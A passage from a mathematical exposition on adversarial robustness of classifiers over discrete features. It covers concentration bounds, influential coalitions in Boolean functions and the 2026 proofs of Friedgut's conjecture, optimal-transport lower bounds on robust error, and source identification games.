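The error-region argument applies only to classifiers that make mistakes, because a perfect one has no error region. However, Mahloujifar and colleagues show that the same method also bounds prediction-change risk, whatever the clean error. Suppose a classifier gives each of two labels to half of all n-bit strings. For each label, at most 1% of all strings are more than 1.17√n flips from a string with that label. An attacker with that budget can therefore change at least 98% of the predictions, even if the classifier is perfect. But as with parity, the new predictions may be correct.

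The second requirement is that the features are close to independent. Suppose each input consists of 100 fair coin flips, each copied 101 times, so n = 10,100. The classifier and the true labelling both determine each flip by majority vote over its copies, so an attacker must alter 51 copies to change one flip. If the classifier's errors form a ball containing 1% of the original 100-bit strings, raising the error to 50% takes 12 × 51 = 612 changes. If all 10,100 bits were independent, the same increase would take 118 changes.

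The features do not always have to be fully independent. In a random ordering of n items, the positions depend on each other because each item appears only once, but Mahloujifar and colleagues list such orderings among the distributions that are concentrated under the Hamming distance. The argument also works if the features are independent within each class, an assumption used in early spam filters. We can then apply Talagrand's inequality to each class separately, with the inputs that the classifier assigns to another class as the set to be reached. This bounds the corrupted-instance risk, provided the classifier makes some errors on each class.

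### Is real data concentrated?

The researchers who proved these theorems do not claim that the theorems settle the question for real data. Diochnos and colleagues suggest that their results might carry over if a smooth function can generate realistic data from simple random inputs. An attacker could then change the data slightly by slightly changing the random input. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave the question of whether images are concentrated to future work. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voices.

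Two of these researchers later helped to develop a method for measuring concentration directly, described in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). The method searches for the slowest-growing set that contains a given share of the data. They applied it to two standard collections of small images, measuring distance by the changes in pixel values. If such a set grows slowly, concentration does not rule out a robust classifier that makes its errors in that set.

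In most settings, they found sets that grew much more slowly than the errors of the best robustly trained models, so they concluded that concentration is not the only reason those models are weak. This does not mean that a better classifier can be learned, because the method finds a possible error region but not a way to learn a classifier that has it.

Later work strengthened this conclusion. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched among sets bounded by a flat surface and obtained tighter estimates with about a tenth of the data. It ruled out concentration as the reason researchers have not found robust models for these images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the limits on robustness also depend on the labels, which a measure of the inputs alone leaves out.

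Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the effect of the number of features by shrinking high-resolution images to several smaller sizes while keeping their content the same. At higher resolutions, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space of possible images. Most concentration theorems instead assume that each class is spread widely over the space.

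Attacks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose, as those theorems predict. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks causes this. Their study also concerns images and pixel distances, so it does not establish how concentrated texts, tables or programs are under the Hamming distance.

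## How many features must be controlled when the positions are fixed

The √n attacks work because the attacker sees the input before choosing which features to change. A fixed-position attacker must choose the features before seeing the input and can adapt only their values. How much this restriction protects a classifier depends on the function it computes.

Fixing the positions in advance makes a majority vote only slightly more robust. With a million uniform bits, an attacker who picks the positions for each input needs at most 1,163 changes to make the majority 1 on 99% of inputs. An attacker who must use the same positions for every input can do this by controlling about 2,320 bits and always setting them to 1. The number only doubles because about half of the controlled bits would have been 1 anyway. Other functions force the attacker to control many more features, but there is a limit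 to how many.

### Influence

Suppose the classifier outputs 0 or 1. The influence of a feature is the probability that the output still depends on that feature after all the others have taken random values. If the feature is a bit, this is the probability that flipping it changes the output.

A coalition is a set of features under the attacker's control. Its influence is the probability that both outputs are possible after the other features take random values. The attacker can change a prediction exactly when both outputs are possible, so a coalition's influence is the fixed-position attacker's success rate under the prediction-change definition. The earlier success rates of 27.3% and 54.7% against the majority of nine bits are therefore the influences of a single bit and a pair of bits.

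An attacker often wants one particular output. Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai (2024), in *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I*, therefore split influence into two parts. A coalition's influence towards 1 is how much it can raise the probability of output 1, and its influence towards 0 is the same for output 0. The two add up to its total influence. For x1 AND x2 on uniform bits, a coalition of both bits can raise the probability of output 1 from 1/4 to 1 and that of output 0 from 3/4 to 1, so its influence is 3/4 towards 1 and 1/4 towards 0.

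### Collective coin flipping

These definitions come from a distributed computing problem that Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced in 1985. A group of n players wants to agree on a random bit by broadcasting messages, but some players may cheat. The problem is trivial if everyone is honest, since one player can toss a coin for all (Meka 2015, *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial*). It is difficult otherwise because the cheaters can work together and wait to hear the honest players' messages before sending their own.

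In a one-round protocol, each player broadcasts one random message and a fixed function of all the messages gives the result. If the players are features and the function is a classifier, the cheating players correspond to an attacker who controls fixed positions. Protocols with more rounds can resist cheating much better. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2019) cites protocols that withstand coalitions of any fixed share of the players below half, in a number of rounds that barely grows with n. A classifier reads its whole input at once, so only the one-round results apply to it.

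The defence depends on the attacker choosing the positions in advance. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park (2015), in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, studied an attacker who sees every message before deciding which ones to replace. No one-round protocol can withstand more than √n such replacements, up to logarithmic factors, however long the messages are.

### The theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial

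A function is balanced if it outputs 1 on exactly half of all bit strings. The influences of its n bits add up to at least 1, so some bit has an influence of at least 1/n. This bound is too weak to guarantee a small coalition, because if each controlled bit raised the probability of output 1 by only 1/(2n), going from 50% to 99% would take 98% of the bits.

In 1988, Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, improved this by a factor of log n. If a function outputs 1 on a share t of all n-bit strings, some bit has an influence of at least

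c · t(1 − t) · log n / n

where c is a constant that does not depend on the function or on n. By applying the theorem repeatedly, one finds that O(n/log n) fixed positions are enough to force either output of a balanced function on almost all inputs. The notation O(n/log n) means at most a constant times n/log n.

Filmus (2025), in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis (ECOPRO)*, sketches the proof. When the outputs are −1 and 1, every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. A bit's influence is the total squared weight of the parities that include it. The influences therefore add up to the average number of bits in a parity, where each parity counts in proportion to its squared weight.

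If this sum is at least a constant times log n, the average influence is large enough. If it is smaller, at least half of the squared weight is on parities of few bits. But flipping a bit with very little influence changes the output on very few inputs, and a function that is nonzero on very few inputs has almost all its squared weight on parities of many bits. So in this second case, some bit must have an influence of at least about 1/√n, which is far more than the theorem requires.

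### Building the coalition one bit at a time

A function is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 in the input never changes the output from 1 to 0. An attacker who wants output 1 therefore has no reason to set a controlled bit to 0. For a balanced monotone function, the attacker can build a coalition as follows.

1. Find the bit with the most influence and fix it at 1. On the inputs where this bit decides the output, it was already 1 half of the time, so the probability of output 1 rises by half of the bit's influence.
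2. The other bits are still uniform, and the output is still a monotone function of them, so the theorem applies again. Fix the most influential of these bits at 1, and continue.
3. Let r be the share of inputs that still give output 0. Since output 1 is now at least as common as output 0, each step reduces r by at least a fraction c·log n/(4n).
4. After m steps, r is at most ½e^(−cm·log n/(4n)). It falls to ε or less once m reaches (4n/(c·log n)) · ln(1/(2ε)).

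For the majority of nine bits, the probability of output 1 rises from 50% to 64%, 77%, 89%, 97% and finally 100%.

The attacker chooses both the positions and the values before seeing any input, so this is a universal perturbation that overwrites those bits with 1s. Overwriting bits with 0s in the same way forces the output to 0. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound on m by only 2.4.

Forcing the output on every input can be much harder. Bourgain and colleagues note that half the positions are always enough for a balanced function. They also construct functions that output 1 about half the time and on which every coalition of 49% of the bits fails to force the output on at least a 1/n^C fraction of inputs, where C is a constant.

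If a function is not monotone, we first convert it into one that is. For every pair of strings that differ only in the first bit, if exactly one has output 1, we assign that output to the string whose first bit is 1. We then do the same for each of the other bits. The resulting function is monotone and has the same share of 1s, and no coalition has more power over it than over the original. A coalition that controls the new function therefore also controls the original, but the values it sets may have to depend on the rest of the input. Parity is again the extreme case, since an attacker who controls one bit can force either output, but only if they know the other bits.

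### Functions that resist small coalitions

Ben-Or and Linial's tribes function shows that the bound for a single bit is the best possible, apart from the constant. The function divides the bits into groups called tribes and outputs 1 if at least one tribe is all 1s. With a million bits in 62,500 tribes of 16, the output is 1 on 61% of inputs. Each bit decides the output on about one input in 85,000, compared with one in 1,250 for a majority vote.

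But tribes is a poor defence against an attacker who wants output 1, because controlling one whole tribe of 16 bits forces that output every time. Output 0 is much harder to force, because the attacker has to fix a bit at 0 in every tribe. Even to get output 0 on 99% of inputs, they must control a bit in each of about 61,800 of the 62,500 tribes.

*The influence of large coalitions* (Ajtai and Linial, 1993) gives a function that is hard to control in both directions. Its basic form is an AND of many tribes functions, each dividing the same bits into tribes differently. The tribes are small enough that each function seldom outputs 0, which keeps the AND roughly balanced. Controlling one tribe now fixes the output of only one of the many functions.

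The following argument roughly explains the function's resistance. Suppose each tribe has w bits, and a typical division puts the s bits of a coalition in s different tribes.

- To get output 1, the coalition must repair every tribes function that would output 0. One member completes its tribe only if the other w − 1 bits are all 1, so the chance of repairing a given function is about s/2^(w−1).
- To get output 0, the coalition can spoil s tribes in each division. This multiplies a tribes function's small probability of outputting 0 by only about e^(s/2^w).

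Neither strategy achieves much unless s is comparable to 2^w, which is of order n/(log n)² in this construction. A coalition could still be dangerous if it happened to be concentrated in a few tribes in many of the divisions. Ajtai and Linial used random divisions to show that suitable ones exist, but their proof does not give an efficient way to compute the function. Meka found an explicit set of divisions that works equally well. *Resilient functions* (Ivanov and Viola, 2024) simplified the construction and extended it to independent bits that are all 1 with the same probability, not necessarily 1/2.

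For uniform bits, a gap remains between the coalitions of order n/(log n)² that this function can withstand and those of order n/log n that defeat every balanced function. Ivanov and Viola describe improving on Ajtai and Linial's bound as a long-standing open problem.

### Larger alphabets

*The influence of variables in product spaces*, a 1992 paper by Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial, extended the theory to features with any number of possible values. The first theorem still holds with the same order of magnitude, so a balanced function of n independent features always has one with influence of at least order log n/n. The paper also stated, incorrectly, that order n/log n features could control either output on nearly all inputs, as they can for bits.

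Let the alphabet be 0, 1, …, n − 1, with all symbols equally likely, and let the function output 1 if no symbol in the string is 0. The function resembles a filter that approves only messages with no forbidden word. It outputs 1 with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% for large n. An attacker who controls one feature can always force output 0 by setting that feature to 0.

Forcing output 1 is much harder, because every feature outside the coalition must also be nonzero. With s controlled features, the probability of output 1 is (1 − 1/n)^(n−s). If n is a million, controlling 50,000 features raises this probability only from 36.8% to 38.7%, and reaching 99% takes about 990,000 features.

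The step-by-step argument fails here even though every feature has an influence of about 37%. For bits, controlling a feature can always raise the probability of output 1 by half the feature's influence. In this example, almost all of a feature's influence is towards output 0. The feature is already nonzero with probability 1 − 1/n, so fixing it at a nonzero symbol raises the probability of output 1 by only about 0.37/n.

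Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]^n via the Junta Theorem*, recalls finding the mistake in the 1992 paper as a first-year graduate student. The paper itself contained the counterexample, as an illustration of a different point. One feature can still force output 0 in that example, so he asked whether a small coalition can always force at least one of the two outputs, and published this as a conjecture in 2004. A coalition is small if its share of the features tends to zero as n grows, whatever the alphabet.

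In 2019, Filmus and colleagues proved the special case of independent bits with any probabilities, where a coalition of order n·log log n/log n can force one of the outputs. One can write each symbol from a larger alphabet as several bits, but the bound then depends on the number of bits per symbol.

### The two proofs of 2026

Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved the full conjecture in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (September 2026). For any alphabet, O(n/√log n) features are enough to force one of the outputs on all but a fraction ε of inputs, where the constant depends only on ε. They first reduce the problem to monotone functions, which here means that the symbols are ordered and raising a symbol never changes the output from 1 to 0. They then try to force output 0, and switch to output 1 if they get stuck.

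1. Let δ be a small constant times √(log n)/n. If fixing some feature at its lowest symbol raises the probability of output 0 by at least δ, fix it there.
2. Repeat this step. There can be at most 1/δ repetitions, which is of order n/√log n. If the probability of output 0 reaches 1 − ε, the fixed features are the coalition.
3. If no suitable feature is left before then, the remaining influences towards 0 add up to at most nδ, a small constant times √log n. A lemma says that when this total is τ and output 1 is not too rare, a coalition of at most e^(Cτ²) features can force output 1. Here this is at most √n.
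4. The attacker no longer needs to control the features fixed earlier. They were at their lowest symbols, the worst values for output 1, so letting them vary can only help.

In the counterexample, fixing the first feature at 0 is enough. If the function instead outputs 1 whenever the highest symbol appears anywhere, no feature has enough influence towards 0, so the argument skips to the third step. Setting any single feature to the highest symbol forces output 1.

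The proof of the lemma replaces each symbol with many independent bits that are rarely 1. Each bit has an assigned symbol, and together the bits represent the highest symbol whose bit is 1. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani then apply a 2012 theorem of Hamed Hatami about functions of such bits. The √log n comes from the square in the exponent, since the coalition would be too large if τ² exceeded a small multiple of log n. They used ChatGPT Pro to explore ideas and prove several technical parts.

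The AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra then wrote a simpler proof with a better bound, O(n/(ε·log n)), published in October 2026. Friedgut gave it the manuscript and asked whether his own, weaker junta theorem could replace Hatami's. His theorem is that a function of uniform bits with low total influence is close to one that depends on only a few of them. In a second prompt, he suggested a way to convert the features directly into bits. He says that these two suggestions were his only mathematical contribution, and that a weaker model had earlier failed to prove the conjecture for him.

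The new proof starts by changing how the inputs are drawn. Each feature keeps its ordinary random value with probability 1 − ρ, takes its highest value with probability t, and takes its lowest with probability ρ − t. As t increases from 0 to ρ, the probability of output 1 rises by at most 1. The rate at which it rises is the sum of the features' influences, so for some t this sum is at most 1/ρ.

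The junta theorem then gives a coalition of at most e^(A/(ρε)) features, for a constant A, that forces some output b on nearly all of these altered inputs. The proof next replaces every extreme value with the extreme that favours b, which can only help. The altered inputs are now ordinary inputs in which a random set of about ρn features is fixed at that extreme. The attacker can therefore control such a set as well, and some set of at most 2ρn features works. The whole coalition has at most

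e^(A/(ρε)) + 2ρn

features. Choosing ρ = 2A/(ε·ln n) makes the first term √n and the second 4An/(ε·ln n). For a monotone function, the positions, the values and the target output are all fixed before the attacker sees any input.

### The bounds at a million features

The following figures ignore all constants and use logarithms to base 2.

| Number of features | n = 1,000,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
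| √n | 1,000 | Enough to overturn a majority vote, even with fixed positions |
| n/(log n)² | about 2,500 | Ajtai and Linial's function withstands coalitions of this order |
| n/log n | about 50,000 | Enough to force either output of a balanced function of uniform bits, or one output with any alphabet |
| n/√log n | about 224,000 | The September 2026 bound for any alphabet |

Constants can easily outweigh these differences. Another function from Ben-Or and Linial takes majorities of three bits, then majorities of three of those results, and so on. It withstands coalitions of order n^0.63, which is eventually much smaller than n/(log n)². But with constants ignored, n^0.63 is about 6,100 for a million features, and it stays larger than n/(log n)² until n reaches about 40 million.

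The October bound is even less informative for inputs of this size. If ε·ln n is at most 2A, the attacker in the proof controls all n features. Since A is at least 1, this happens with a million features and an ε of 10%. It is also still open whether order n/log n is the best possible for large alphabets.

### From forced outputs to wrong answers

Forcing an output changes only the predictions that differed from it. If a classifier gives each label to half of all inputs, always forcing output 1 changes at most half of its predictions. With uniform bits, the attacker can change nearly all predictions by combining a coalition for output 1 with one for output 0 and using whichever is needed for each input. The new predictions may be correct, because none of these theorems involve true labels.

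With larger alphabets, the attacker may not be able to force the output they want. In the counterexample, a spammer who controls a few words can make the filter block any message, but can hardly help a message get through. Filmus and colleagues show that the same problem arises with bits when one value is much more likely than the other. If each bit is 1 with probability 1/n, a single bit can force an OR of all the bits to output 1, but no small coalition can force it to output 0.

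Rare outputs can be hard to force even with uniform bits. Bourgain and colleagues construct functions that output 1 on an exponentially small share of strings, where no coalition of 49% of the bits can raise that share by more than a negligible amount. When there are more than two labels and the bits are uniform, an attacker can still force any label that is not too rare, because one can treat all the other labels as a single output. For independent bits with other probabilities, Filmus and colleagues proved only that an attacker can force at least one label.

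The proofs of Friedgut's conjecture allow symbols to have unequal probabilities, because one can generate any distribution from a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The features must still be independent. If they are all copies of a single coin flip, as in the previous section, no coalition of fewer than half of them can change the majority vote.

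## The lowest error any classifier can reach

The √n theorems assume a classifier that already makes some mistakes. If we know the data distribution, we can also ask how low the corrupted-instance risk can be for any classifier. Under this risk, an attack succeeds if the prediction on the altered input differs from the original input's label. The lowest possible risk can be well above zero even when a perfect classifier exists for unaltered inputs.

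### Inputs in conflict

Suppose one input belongs to class A, another belongs to class B, and some string lies within the budget of both. An attacker can turn either input into that string. The classifier has to give the string a single label, so it must be wrong about one of the two inputs. We say the two inputs conflict.

With a Hamming budget of k, two inputs conflict exactly when they differ in at most 2k positions. If they do, copying half of the differing symbols from one input into the other gives a string within k changes of both. If they differ in more than 2k positions, no such string exists.

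This rule can fail for other distances. Dohmatob points out that it works when any two inputs have a third halfway between them. Strings at an odd Hamming distance have no exact midpoint, but the rule still holds because budgets are whole numbers. On the loan form with a weight of 5 for the employer, two applications that differ only in the employer are at distance 5. With a budget of 3, that distance is less than twice the budget, but the applications do not conflict because the attacker cannot change the employer on either. In such cases, we have to check directly whether the balls meet.

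### Two classes

Let class A contain 0000 and 0011, and let class B contain 0111 and 1111. Each input has probability 1/4. The Hamming distances between the classes are:

| | 0111 | 1111 |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 3 | 4 |
| 0011 | 1 | 2 |

With no flips allowed, no inputs conflict, and a classifier that answers A for strings with at most two 1s makes no errors. With one flip allowed, inputs conflict if their distance is at most 2, so 0011 conflicts with both members of class B. With two flips allowed, every member of A conflicts with every member of B.

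A matching is a set of conflicting pairs in which no input appears twice. Any classifier must fail on at least one input in each pair, so the largest matching gives a lower bound on the risk. With one flip, every conflict involves 0011, so the largest matching has one pair and the risk is at least 1/4. With two flips, we can match 0000 with 0111 and 0011 with 1111, so the risk is at least 1/2.

Some classifier always reaches this bound. By the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory, the largest matching between two classes has as many pairs as the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one member of every conflict. The classifier can accept errors on the inputs in that set. No two of the remaining inputs conflict, so it can answer A on every string within the budget of a remaining A input, and B on all other strings. In the example with one flip, it accepts an error on 0011 and answers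 A only for strings with at most one 1. No single flip can make it wrong on the other three inputs, so its risk is exactly 1/4.

If the inputs have different probabilities, an input can divide its probability among several partners, and the least risk is the largest total probability we can match, counting each pair once. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, express this as a problem of moving probability from one class to the other at the lowest cost. Moving probability between two conflicting inputs is free, and any other move costs 1 per unit. If the classes are equally likely and C is the lowest total cost of moving all of class A's probability onto class B, then

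least corrupted-instance risk = (1 − C)/2

With one flip, moving the half of class A at 0011 to 0111 adds nothing to C. The half at 0000 has no conflicts, and moving it adds 1 per unit. So C = 1/2, and the risk is 1/4.

We can check that no better plan exists with an equivalent formula from Dohmatob. For each set of A inputs, we take the share of class A that the set contains and subtract the share of class B that conflicts with the set. C is the largest such difference. The set containing only 0000 holds half of class A and conflicts with no B inputs, so C is at least 1/2.

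The matching also gives the attacker a strategy that works against every classifier. With one flip allowed, the attacker leaves 0011 alone and turns 0111 into 0011. The classifier receives 0011 either way, and the two originals are equally likely, so it is wrong half of the time. The attacker needs to know the data distribution and the input's class, but not the classifier.

In this example, no classifier can minimize both clean error and risk under attack. A classifier with no clean error must label 0011 as A and 0111 as B. One flip turns either input into the other, so the classifier's risk under attack is at least 1/2. To reach the minimum of 1/4, it must mislabel 0011 even without an attack, which raises its clean error to 1/4.

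In the earlier example of uniform bits with the true label c = x1 AND x2, the classifier that always answers 0 had a corrupted-instance risk of 1/4 with one flip. No classifier can do better, because every input with label 1 conflicts with the input we get by flipping its first bit, and these pairs form a matching of weight 1/4. This bound does not apply to error-region risk, which is always 0 for the true labelling.

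### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the lowest error depends on whether several inputs can all be changed into the same string. One example uses two-letter strings over the alphabet a, b, c, with one change allowed and three equally likely inputs, each from a different class.

- If the inputs are aa, ba and ca, the attacker can turn all of them into aa. The classifier can be right about only one, so the least risk is 2/3.
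- If the inputs are aa, bb and cc, each pair still conflicts. For example, aa and bb can both become ab. But no two-letter string is within one change of all three.

For aa, bb and cc, a classifier can lower its risk by using randomness. When an input has two different letters, it picks one of the two corresponding classes with equal probability. If the attacker has to choose the change before this random pick, each input gets the right label at least half of the time, and the risk is 1/2. A classifier without randomness can protect only one of the three inputs, so its risk is at least 2/3. With two classes, randomness never reduces the lowest achievable risk.

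Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, describe such conflicts with a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two points. A set of inputs forms an edge if they all belong to different classes and their balls share a string. Let p_v be the probability of input v, and let q_v be the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. The highest possible accuracy under attack is then the solution of a linear program:

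maximise the sum of p_v·q_v, with every q_v ≥ 0 and the q_v in each edge adding up to at most 1

Single inputs also count as edges, which keeps each q_v at or below 1. For aa, bb and cc, the best solution sets every q_v to 1/2. For aa, ba and ca, the three values can add up to at most 1. If one of three such inputs has at least half the total probability, the three-way conflict makes no difference, because the classifier does best by always giving that input's label.

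The program can be too large to solve. With ten classes of 5,000 inputs each, about 10³⁷ groups might be edges. Dai and colleagues also calculate weaker bounds from small edges only. Using only pairs is equivalent to giving the classifier a list of two classes, one of which is correct. This bound cannot exceed 1/2, since setting every q_v to 1/2 satisfies every constraint on pairs. Finding the best classifier without randomness is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known.

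With real-valued data, the least risk can jump after a tiny change in the data. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three classes, one of which starts just too far away to conflict with the other two. As that class moves closer, the least risk stays at 1/3, then jumps to 2/3 when all three can reach the same point. With a fixed set of strings, a small change in their probabilities changes the least risk only slightly, but allowing one more flip can double the risk, as in the four-bit example.

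### How far trained classifiers are from the bound

Researchers have used these bounds to estimate how much classifiers can still improve. They tested on images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), mostly with Euclidean distances, so their results do not directly apply to texts or tables.

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues compared two classes from each collection, using 2,000 training images per class. They trained neural networks on attacked examples and tested them on the same data. The networks' error was above the lower bound, and the gap grew with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, training failed. The true gap may be larger, because a stronger attack might have found more errors.

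One possible explanation is that networks are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, a smoother measure that penalises a low probability for the correct label, rather than the number of errors. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) calculates the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 5.0, the minimum was 0.401 and ordinary robust training reached 0.451. This gap is smaller than the one for the number of errors, but it does not disappear, so the choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation.

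The gap was much larger with more classes. Dai and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At a budget where the least possible error was close to 0, the network's error under attack was not much below 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing. Larger networks reduced the error slightly at small budgets but not at larger ones.

They also looked up the best models with proofs of robustness on a public leaderboard. At every budget in the table, the lower bound for the training images was 0.

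| Images | Budget | Error of best certified model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% |

For all ten classes, conflicts larger than pairs hardly affected the bound at small budgets. With a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, the training images formed about 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way conflicts, but including them did not change the result. Counting only pairs may therefore be enough at the budgets researchers normally use.

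A bound of 0 on the training images means only that no two training images from different classes conflict, not that a robust classifier exists for new images. In the 2021 study, the bound rose as the sample grew, because a larger sample contains more conflicts. On artificial data from a known distribution, the difference between the bound for a sample and the true bound grew with the number of features.

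The difference can be extreme for strings. Suppose the label is the parity of 100 random bits. Flipping one bit changes the parity, so we can match every input with one from the other class, and the least corrupted-instance risk is 1/2 with a single flip. But in a sample of 1,000 such strings, all pairs almost certainly differ in more than 20 positions, so the bound we calculate from the sample would be 0 even for a budget of ten flips.

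I would therefore read the measured gaps as evidence about how well current training fits its own data.

 They say less about how robust a classifier could be on new inputs.

### Which source produced this sequence?

Information theorists study a related problem in which the defender sees one long sequence and has to decide where it came from. Barni and Tondi call this the source identification game, and their *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013) mentions spam filtering and network intrusion detection among the game's applications.

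Source X represents normal conditions and source Y represents something suspicious. Each produces n independent symbols from the same finite alphabet, with probabilities P_X and P_Y respectively. The attacker takes a sequence from Y and alters it so that the defender will attribute it to X. Each change of symbol is assigned a distance, and the average distance per symbol must not exceed L. The defender must keep the probability of rejecting a genuine sequence from X below 2^(−λn), for a chosen λ, and tries to accept as few altered sequences as possible.

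The defender may use only the frequencies of the symbols, not their order. Without an attacker, the order would provide no useful information because the symbols are independent. An attacker could leave detectable patterns in the order, however, so ignoring it may discard useful evidence. Barni and Tondi adopt this restriction because the full game is too hard to solve.

Both players compare frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise:

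KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all symbols a, of P(a)·log₂(P(a)/Q(a))

For long sequences, their best strategies are as follows.

- The defender accepts a sequence if the divergence of its symbol frequencies from P_X is below λ − q·log₂(n+1)/n, where q is the size of the alphabet. The correction is small for long sequences. With two symbols and n = 1,000, it is about 0.02.
- The attacker considers every sequence within the cost limit and picks the one whose frequencies have the smallest divergence from P_X.

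The defender's rule is the best one whatever the attacker does, and it does not depend on P_Y. The attacker can therefore assume that a rational defender will use it.

### The security margin

Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, define the security margin as the amount the attacker must be able to change to make the two sources indistinguishable. Below this margin, the defender can choose a small enough λ to make both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the sequence gets longer. At or above it, no choice of λ achieves this.

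The security margin provably equals the earth mover distance between P_X and P_Y. The name comes from picturing the two distributions as piles of earth. The earth mover distance is the smallest average distance the earth must move to reshape one pile into the other, where the distance from symbol i to symbol j is that of changing i into j.

Suppose X is a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.2, Y is a fair coin, and each changed symbol adds 1 to the distance. In 1,000 tosses, X gives about 200 ones and Y gives about 500. To make Y's output look like X's, the attacker has to turn about 300 ones into zeros, so the margin is 0.3 changes per symbol. For any two coins, the margin is the difference between their probabilities of giving 1.

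Random noise of the same strength would not hide the source. If we flip each result of the fair coin with probability 0.3, about half are still ones, because about as many ones become zeros as zeros become ones.

An attacker whose limit is below the margin can still increase the number of tosses the defender needs. With a limit of 0.2 changes per symbol, the attacker can succeed only when the fair coin gives about 40% ones or fewer. The probability of this falls roughly as 2^(−0.029n), while the probability that an unaltered sequence passes as genuine falls roughly as 2^(−0.278n). The defender therefore needs about 690 tosses instead of 72 to bring the probability of error down to one in a million.

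For larger alphabets, the margin depends on how distance is measured. Suppose one source of product reviews gives one, two and three stars with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If every change counts as a distance of 1, the margin is 0.3. If the distance is the number of stars by which a rating changes, the margin is 0.6, because 30% of the ratings have to move by two stars.

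The margin stays the same if both players know X only from a training sequence whose length grows in proportion to n. Barni and Tondi found this remarkable because the lack of exact knowledge otherwise favours the attacker. That lack affects how quickly the errors shrink but not which sources the defender can eventually tell apart. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) shows that the attacker can make more sources indistinguishable by supplying some of the training data.

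### An attacker who alters both sources

Some attackers also want the defender to reject genuine sequences. For example, someone might flood an intrusion detector with harmless traffic that looks malicious. Tondi and colleagues let the attacker alter sequences from both sources, with an average distortion of up to Δ₀ per symbol for one and Δ₁ for the other. Because genuine sequences may now be altered too, the defender considers every original the attacker could have started from and uses the smallest divergence from the normal source.

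If the cost is a true distance, the sources are indistinguishable whenever their earth mover distance is at most Δ₀ + Δ₁, so only the sum of the two limits matters. In the coin example, the limits could be 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to the same 0.3 as before. The attacker could then raise the share of ones from 20% to 30% for one coin and lower it from 50% to 30% for the other.

Under other distance measures, altering both sources can take less total change than altering one. Suppose one source always produces 0, the other always produces 2, and the distance between two numbers is the square of their difference. Turning 2 into 0 changes each symbol by a distance of 4. If the attacker can alter both sources, it can turn both outputs into 1, which takes a distance of 1 per symbol for each source, or 2 in total.

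### Comparing the two frameworks

In both frameworks, the attacker tries to make two distributions overlap, and optimal transport determines how much change this takes. The defender has to identify which distribution the original input came from, as under the corrupted-instance definition. But the matching bound gives the exact minimum error for inputs of a fixed length, whose features may depend on each other in any way. The security margin assumes independent symbols and only determines whether the errors approach zero as the sequence grows.

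The budgets are more alike than they seem. The game limits the average cost within each sequence, which effectively caps the changes to that sequence, with a higher cap for longer sequences.

We can therefore apply both to the same example. Suppose the two coins are equally likely, the defender sees 1,000 tosses, and the attacker can flip up to k of them whichever coin produced them. The matching bound then gives approximately these values for the least error:

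| Flips allowed | Share of tosses | Least error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 2% |
| 130 | 13% | 8% |
| 140 | 14% | 24% |
| 150 | 15% | 47% |

In the game, the threshold is 15%, where the limits for the two coins add up to 0.3. With 1,000 tosses, the defender's error is already high somewhat below that threshold. With longer sequences, the error would rise from almost zero to almost 50% within a narrower range around 15%.

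These budgets are much larger than the √n changes that overturn a classifier with a fixed clean error. The two results are compatible because here the clean error falls exponentially as the sequence grows. In the earlier bounds, the number of changes grows with √(n·ln(1/ε)), where ε is the clean error. If ln(1/ε) is proportional to n, so is the number of changes.

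## Learning a robust classifier from examples

The lower bounds in the previous section depend on the data distribution, but a learner usually has only a sample of labelled inputs. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning describes when such a sample is enough. The learner knows a class of possible rules that includes the true labelling c. It receives m random inputs with their true labels and returns a classifier h. With probability at least 1 − δ, h must have an error of at most ε on new inputs from the same distribution. A class is efficiently learnable if some learner achieves this for every rule in the class and every distribution, with m at most polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. For example, 153 examples are enough to learn which one of 100 bits determines the label, with ε = δ = 0.05.

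Robust PAC learning replaces the error in this definition with a robust risk. The number of examples needed depends heavily on which risk we choose.

### One flip defeats every learner

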